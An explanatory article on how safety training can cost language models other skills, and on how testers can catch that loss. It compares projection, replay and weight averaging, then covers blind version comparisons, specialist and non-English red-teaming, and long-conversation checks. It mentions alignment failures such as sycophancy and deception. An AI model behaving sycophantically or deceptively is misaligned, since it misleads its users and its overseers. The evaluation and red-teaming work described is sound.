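*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports that projection recovered almost all of the loss on IFEval while keeping the gain in safety. Neither replay nor weight averaging did both. But with projection, MMLU scores fell further than they had without any remedy. On Llama 3.1 8B, projection recovered only about 60% of the IFEval loss. Weight averaging recovered more, but with a smaller gain in safety.

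As with replay, the choice of examples decides what the method protects. In a test with DPO alone, the SimpleQA score was 1.9 with general examples about helpfulness and 3.2 with examples about truthfulness. The gradients also go out of date as the model changes. SimpleQA ended at 1.5 without updating them and at 3.4 with recomputing them every five steps. In the SFT experiments, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, and replay took 4 hours 5 minutes.

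Automated searches for repairs also depend on a list of known skills. Anthropic had Claude develop training methods for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as sycophancy and deception, and rejected any method that lowered the trained model's general capabilities. Claude found acceptable methods for all ten. But the check covered only capabilities chosen in advance, and Anthropic acknowledges that the methods may have damaged others. The more repairs a system can try, the more likely it is to find one that damages only capabilities outside the list.

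### Searching for lost capability directly

To find lost skills, a team has to ask testers to look for them. The most useful change is to have testers compare the old and new versions side by side, without knowing which is which. Ganguli and colleagues' interface already showed two responses at each turn, so a team could adapt it by showing one response from each version and asking which is worse. When OpenAI's expert testers felt that a GPT-4o update was slightly off, a direct comparison might have helped them say why.

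Blind comparisons are also easy to analyse. If a tester judges 100 pairs and the versions are equally good, each should win about 50. The smallest split that is significant at the 5% level is 60 to 40. The prompts should come from the tester's ordinary work, because prompts chosen to defeat one version would bias the count. Any clear loss then goes through the same loop as a safety failure.

Some losses are visible only to specialists. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to judge answers about chemistry or weapons. Wan and colleagues found that a reader with programming experience could check code but might accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. A lawyer or a nurse can notice that an answer has lost an important exception even though it reads as fluently as before. The team should choose specialists in the subjects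 its customers use the model for, including subjects that the latest training didn't cover.

Red-teaming in a language other than English needs testers who use that language every day and write their own prompts. Prompts translated from English tend to keep English subjects and phrasing, so they can miss problems with local names, forms of address or regional law. Testers should also check whether the model still answers in the language of the question.

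Long conversations can reveal losses that are too small to see in a single reply. Suppose the old version follows a user's standing instruction in 99% of its replies and the new version in 98%. If errors are independent, the old version will get through 50 replies without a mistake 61% of the time, and the new version only 36%. Most of the conversations in Ganguli and colleagues' study lasted four turns or fewer, which is too short to show such a difference.

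Comparing two versions over a long conversation takes care, because their replies soon diverge and the user's next message no longer suits both. The team can give both versions the same saved history and compare only the next reply. This isolates the difference between them but hides how one mistake leads to another, so the team should also have testers complete the same long task separately with each version, in random order, and compare the finished work.
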